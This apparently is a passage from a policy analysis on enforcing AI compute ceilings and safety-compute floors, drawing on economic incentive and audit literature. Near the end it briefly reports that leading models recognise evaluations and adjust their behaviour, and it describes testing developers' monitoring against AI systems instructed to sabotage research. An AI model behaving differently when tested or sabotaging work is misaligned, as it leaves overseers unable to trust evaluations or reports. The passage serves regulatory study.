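A compute ceiling has to fall as algorithms improve, or it stops restricting anything. If a regulator lowers it whenever a developer reports a more efficient method, developers will keep such methods secret. A schedule that the regulator publishes in advance avoids this, because nothing a developer does this year affects next year's ceiling.

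Developers can then exploit the dates on the schedule. If the ceiling fell to a third of its level every January, developers would hurry to finish large runs in December. If it fell by 8.7% a month, which comes to the same over a year, finishing a month earlier would allow a run only about 10% larger. Each run should be held to the ceiling on the day it ends, because otherwise a developer could register many runs early and let them sit idle. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP today, a four-month run starting now would have to stay below about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, a limit the developer could calculate in advance.

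A fixed schedule may also be wrong about how fast algorithms improve. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that could help correct it, the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. They point out that leading companies may be glad to publish this figure because it advertises their research. But if a compute ceiling depended on it, the same companies would have an incentive to understate their efficiency gains. Averaging across five developers would limit the effect of any one developer's understatement to a fifth of what it hid, but all five would still benefit from hiding something, so independent evaluators would have to take the measurements.

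For a floor, the regulator can reduce the ratchet effect by raising the floor less often and basing each increase on the average excess over several years. When a floor rose every year by 40% of any excess, one extra percentage point of safety work cost the developer $175 million, five times its direct cost of $35 million. If the regulator instead holds the floor fixed for five years and then raises it by 40% of the average excess over that period, one extra point in one year raises the next floor by only 0.08 points, and the total cost is at most $63 million.

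If the floor does not depend on the developer's record, the extra point costs only the $35 million. But the regulator then gives up the information in that record, so if safety work became cheaper or more urgent, the floor would stay too low until the legislature noticed.

### A bonus for truthful announcements

Soviet planners tried to solve a related problem in 1971. Managers could get easier targets by understating what their factories could produce. The reform made a manager's bonus depend on the target the manager announced as well as on output, and Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) explains why this should encourage honesty.

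The planners first give the factory a provisional target. The manager then announces a target, which may be higher or lower, and the factory produces what it can. Suppose the manager earns 2 for each unit by which the announcement exceeds the provisional target, earns a further 1 for each unit produced beyond the announcement, and loses 3 for each unit that falls short of it. If the provisional target is 10 and the factory can produce 15, the results are these:

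| Announcement | For announcing more than 10 | For missing or beating the announcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 × 2 = 20 | −5 × 3 = −15 | 5 |

A manager who can produce 15 units but announces 10 earns 1 instead of 2 for each of the last five. A manager who announces 20 gains 2 for each unit announced but not produced, then loses 3 for it. An accurate announcement earns the most whenever the rate for announced units lies between the rate for extra units and the penalty for missing ones. The Soviet instructions required it to differ from each by at least 30%.

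If the manager is unsure what the factory can produce, the best target to announce is one the factory has a (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 50%, chance of reaching. Planners who needed more certainty could raise the penalty for a shortfall. Raising it from 3 to 6 would increase the chance to (6 − 2)/(6 − 1), or 80%. Weitzman suggests similar terms for American government contracts in which a firm knows more than the government about what a project will cost.

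A regulator could discourage AI developers from reserving test slots they do not need by refunding only part of the price of unused slots and charging more for late bookings. Suppose a slot costs $200,000 if booked in advance, with $100,000 refunded if it goes unused, and $300,000 if booked late. A developer with three models pays $600,000 if it books three slots in advance. It pays $800,000 if it books five and returns two, or if it books one and adds two later. But a leading developer would willingly pay an extra $200,000 to be sure of avoiding a month's delay. The charges would have to be far larger to influence it, and the regulator would then need to lower them for small companies.

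The whole scheme fails if honest announcements lead to harder targets. Suppose that each year's announcement becomes the next year's provisional target, and that the factory produces 15 every year:

| Year | Earned by announcing 15 every year | Earned by announcing 10 every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 15 |

The honest manager does better in the first year, but the dishonest one is ahead by the third. If the planners looked at output as well as announcements, the manager would have a reason to hold back output too.

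The reformers meant to fix the provisional targets for five years at a time. Managers would then do best by forecasting honestly in the first four years. In the fifth, a manager who announces 10 instead of 15 gives up 5 and gains 10 in each of the next five years. Weitzman left this problem out of his formal analysis because it was "very messy". He also noted reports that people at some factories had trouble understanding the scheme. Grigoriadis claims in lecture slides that it failed in practice because of the ratchet effect, but the slides are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. A regulator that wanted honest forecasts from AI developers would have to promise not to use them in setting later quotas, and developers would have to believe that promise.

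### Auditing past offenders more often

American environmental regulators rarely punished the violations they found, and the expected fines were small compared with the cost of obeying the law, yet firms often obeyed it. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation that also suggests how to use a small number of audits. The regulator divides firms into two groups by their records, then inspects the group with bad records more often and fines it more heavily. A firm in that group has reason to comply both to avoid a fine and to have a chance of returning to the other group.

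Suppose complying with a safety floor costs a developer $100 million a year and the law limits fines to $120 million. Each year, auditors have a 10% chance of inspecting a developer with a good record. If they find a breach, they impose no fine but put the developer on a watch list. Developers on the list have a 50% chance of inspection each year, and auditors fine those they find breaking the rule and remove those they find complying from the list. Inspections detect every breach, and the developer values next year's money at 90% of this year's.

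Cheating costs a developer on the list $60 million in expected fines, while complying costs $100 million. But complying also gives it an even chance of leaving the list. Its expected future costs are about $297 million if it starts a year on the list and $141 million if it starts off the list. An even chance of saving the difference, starting next year, is worth about $70 million today. The net cost of complying is therefore about $30 million, which is less than the expected fines, so the developer complies.

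The developer complies only while it is on the list, about one year in six, and cheats the rest of the time. But this policy requires an inspection only about once every six years on average. If the auditors had spread the same number of inspections evenly, the expected fine would have been $20 million and the developer would never have complied.

This may be the best a regulator can do with thousands of factories to watch, but a regulator of five leading AI developers can inspect all of them every year and use their records only to decide how closely to look, for example how many jobs to re-examine. It should not rely on a watch list to enforce a ceiling, since one dangerous run during the five unwatched years might cause a disaster. A developer could also escape a bad record by moving its research to a new subsidiary, unless the regulator applies the record to every company with the same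 owners.

The theory has had mixed support. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants moved between two such groups. Their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) argues that Harrington's result depends heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that their compliance costs are known. AI developers differ a good deal and have reasons to hide their compliance costs.

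*Regulatory dealing* gives a rival explanation for why firms complied, in which the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator might make a similar bargain, perhaps by accepting too few tests from a company that had agreed to protect its model weights. That could be sensible in a particular case, but outsiders would struggle to tell it from favouritism.

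### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

A developer that has broken a rule, perhaps by mistake, usually has no reason to admit it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can give it one without weakening deterrence, by offering anyone who confesses a guaranteed penalty slightly below what they would face on average by keeping quiet. Offenders then prefer to confess, and the regulator does not have to spend money investigating them.

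Suppose a developer saves $526 million by withholding safety compute, and the regulator has a one-in-four chance of proving it. A $2.4 billion fine then has an expected cost of $600 million. The regulator could set a lower fine of $560 million for a developer that reports itself. Obeying the rule would cost the developer $526 million, breaking it and reporting the breach would cost $560 million, and breaking it and hiding the breach would cost $600 million on average. The developer does best to obey, and if one of its departments has broken the rule anyway, it does best to report the breach.

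This works only if the lower penalty is between S and pF. If the maximum fine were $1.2 billion, pF would be only $300 million, and no developer would accept a higher penalty for confessing. A penalty of $280 million would attract confessions, but developers would then withhold the compute, report themselves and keep the $246 million difference between S and the penalty. A discount for confession therefore cannot make up for fines that are too low.

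The timing of a confession matters more in AI safety than in most fields, because if a developer admits before a release that it invented a test result, somebody can still run the test. The regulator should therefore reduce the penalty most for early confessions and not at all once an investigation has begun. Some developers would still delay confessing to see whether anyone was becoming suspicious.

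### Ways to measure and test for a safety floor

When the Superalignment team asked for more compute, it depended on managers who could refuse, and it never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. Volkswagen knew exactly what its test would look like. Each of these problems suggests a change in how a floor works:

| Design | Gaming it limits | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team controls a metered compute account | Refused requests, old chips and false totals | The company can move product researchers into the team |
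| A fixed denominator | Disputes about 20% of what, and postponement | The amount becomes too small as the fleet grows |
| A third party assigns the testers | Choosing a lenient tester | The best-qualified tester may end up elsewhere |
| Unannounced tests | Special preparation for inspections | They disrupt work and expose unfinished research |
| Public funding of testers | Financial pressure from developers | A free service attracts too many bookings |

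Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research, and some of them cover records that a regulator could also use to enforce quotas. One metric is how a company divides its compute among activities such as pre-training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of models and service to customers. Companies already track compute closely to control costs, and software could label each job as it enters the cluster. However, safety research is not a separate category and would be spread across several of the others.

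An account that the safety team controls avoids part of this difficulty, because a meter can record which team ran a job without anyone having to decide what the job was for. The company would then be tempted to change who belonged to the team, so the regulator would also need another of the metrics, the number of researchers in each team. Chan and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy to compile from personnel records, and outsiders can partly check it on LinkedIn. A third metric, from software that classifies what researchers do at their computers, could reveal a "safety" researcher who spent most of the week on a product, but it would also alarm employees who value their privacy.

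Even an honest company could struggle to use its safety compute well. If the quota were a fifth of 100,000 accelerators, a safety staff of 200 would have 100 accelerators each. If the team lost whatever it did not use, it would run pointless experiments to protect its allowance. The team should be able to return hours, as long as the meter records them as unused and the regulator asks why.

The quota has to be based on a number that everyone knows in advance. The regulator could fix it at 175 million chip-hours, but if the developer's fleet doubled, the quota would fall from 20% of the fleet's capacity to 10%. A quota set as a percentage of the current fleet keeps up with growth, but it gives the company a reason to hide chips. Before the fleet doubled, hiding a tenth of it would reduce a 20% quota by 17.5 million chip-hours, worth $70 million. It would probably be better to recalculate the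 quota every quarter from a chip registry and compare the registry with power use. Casper and colleagues add that cost and compute can be checked against each other, because a company's bills may be clear when its compute is not.

The size of a floor also depends on whether it is set in money, staff or chips. Chan and colleagues propose tracking compute as a share of all spending on AI research. If that share rose from 60% to 80% of a $9 billion budget, a 20% floor on compute would rise from $1.08 billion to $1.44 billion, while a 20% floor on the rest, which is mostly staff, would fall from $720 million to $360 million. The law should specify the unit, because a company free to choose would pick the cheaper one each year.

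The Gujarat experiment supports having a third party assign the testers. Unannounced visits would deal with companies that behave well only when they expect an inspection, as some English hospitals did. If a developer gave its safety team less than it was due in a quarter of the year's weeks, four visits in randomly chosen weeks would have a 68% chance of catching at least one of those weeks, and 12 visits would have a 97% chance. Surprise is less effective for testing the models themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, which can happen even if the company had no notice.

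Testers could examine a developer's defences as well as its models. Another proposed metric is how often a developer's monitoring catches an AI system that testers have instructed to sabotage research in a controlled copy of the company's working environment. A developer cannot improve this rate by relabelling jobs, but it could tune its monitoring to the kinds of sabotage it expects, so testers would have to keep inventing new ones.

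Publicly funding testers would cost little compared with the floor itself. Assessing three models a year from each of five developers would take 120 specialists, who would cost $48 million at $400,000 each. A levy could raise this by charging each developer $9.6 million, about 1.4% of what the 20% floor would cost the developer with 100,000 accelerators. The government would collect the levy and pay the testers, so no tester would depend on a particular developer for its fee. Money alone would not produce 120 qualified people, so the booking charges described above would still be needed to keep the queue short.

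The company would still supply all of its own figures. Chan and colleagues recognise that developers might understate automation for fear of government intervention, or might define categories differently. They recommend that outside organisations check the data or collect it themselves. They also class compute records as highly sensitive, because these reveal a company's resources and productivity to its competitors. A regulator would therefore probably have to keep the records confidential and publish only industry totals.

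### Redesigning the 20% floor

The developer with 100,000 accelerators owed 20% of its compute and delivered 5%. A better floor might combine several of these designs. Every quarter, the regulator counts the registered chips and calculates the compute owed, which is 43.8 million chip-hours for this fleet. The company puts that amount into the safety team's account, on the same mix of old and new chips it uses elsewhere. The share may fall to 15% in one quarter but must average 20% over the year. Auditors assigned by a third party arrive unannounced and classify a random sample of the team's jobs. If they find a shortfall, the company makes up the missing compute and pays a fine for each missing chip-hour.

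A meter would make it hard for the company to spend 5% of its compute on safety and report 20%, but the company could still run product work in the safety account. If it can disguise 5 of the 20 percentage points this way before the pattern becomes obvious, it gains 43.8 million chip-hours a year from evasion instead of 131 million. The 5-point figure is a guess, and the penalties change in proportion to it.

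Repayment reduces the necessary fine further, because a company that has to return the compute loses its gain as well. The fine then has to exceed S/p − S instead of S/p. The minimum fines for a year's evasion are as follows:

| Floor | S | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, chip-hour worth $4 | $526 million | $2.10 billion | $1.05 billion | $657 million |
| Original, chip-hour worth $10 | $1.31 billion | $5.26 billion | $2.63 billion | $1.64 billion |
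| Redesigned, chip-hour worth $4 | $175 million | $701 million | $350 million | $219 million |
| Redesigned, chip-hour worth $10 | $438 million | $1.75 billion | $876 million | $548 million |
| Redesigned with repayment, chip-hour worth $10 | $438 million | $1.31 billion | $438 million | $110 million |

A fine of $1.2 billion, the EU's maximum for a company with $40 billion in sales, would not deter evasion of the original floor at any of these probabilities if chips were scarce. It would deter evasion of the redesigned floor with repayment at p = 0.5, but would fall slightly short at p = 0.25 unless the auditors treated each quarter as a separate breach. If they had a one-in-four chance of proving each breach, the fine for a quarter would have to exceed only $329 million, but this would require four good audits a year instead of one.

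Comparing rows down the table overstates the benefit of the redesign if p differs between the two kinds of evasion. A missing 15% of compute is easy to see on a meter, so p might be 0.8 for the original kind of evasion once the meter was running. Disguised product work is much harder to prove, so its p might be 0.25. With those values, the redesign lowers the fine needed in a shortage only from $1.64 billion to $1.31 billion. Most of the remaining problem would be deciding what counts as safety research, which is the problem auditors find hardest.

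Fining developers for each missing chip-hour removes the advantage that a fixed maximum fine gives to large-scale cheating. If developers must also repay the missing compute and each chip-hour is worth $10, the fine would have to exceed $30 per missing chip-hour at p = 0.25, $10 at p = 0.5 and $2.50 at p = 0.8. But a fine of this kind also punishes honest mistakes. If the auditors and the company disagreed about 1% of the company's compute, the company would owe $88 million at the middle rate, on top of repayment. The regulator could ignore differences of up to one percentage point, but every developer could then keep 8.8 million chip-hours of safety compute each year without risk, worth $88 million in a shortage, and some would certainly do so. Setting the legal floor at 21% would recover the difference from those developers, but it would also make honest developers do more safety work than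 anyone had meant to require.
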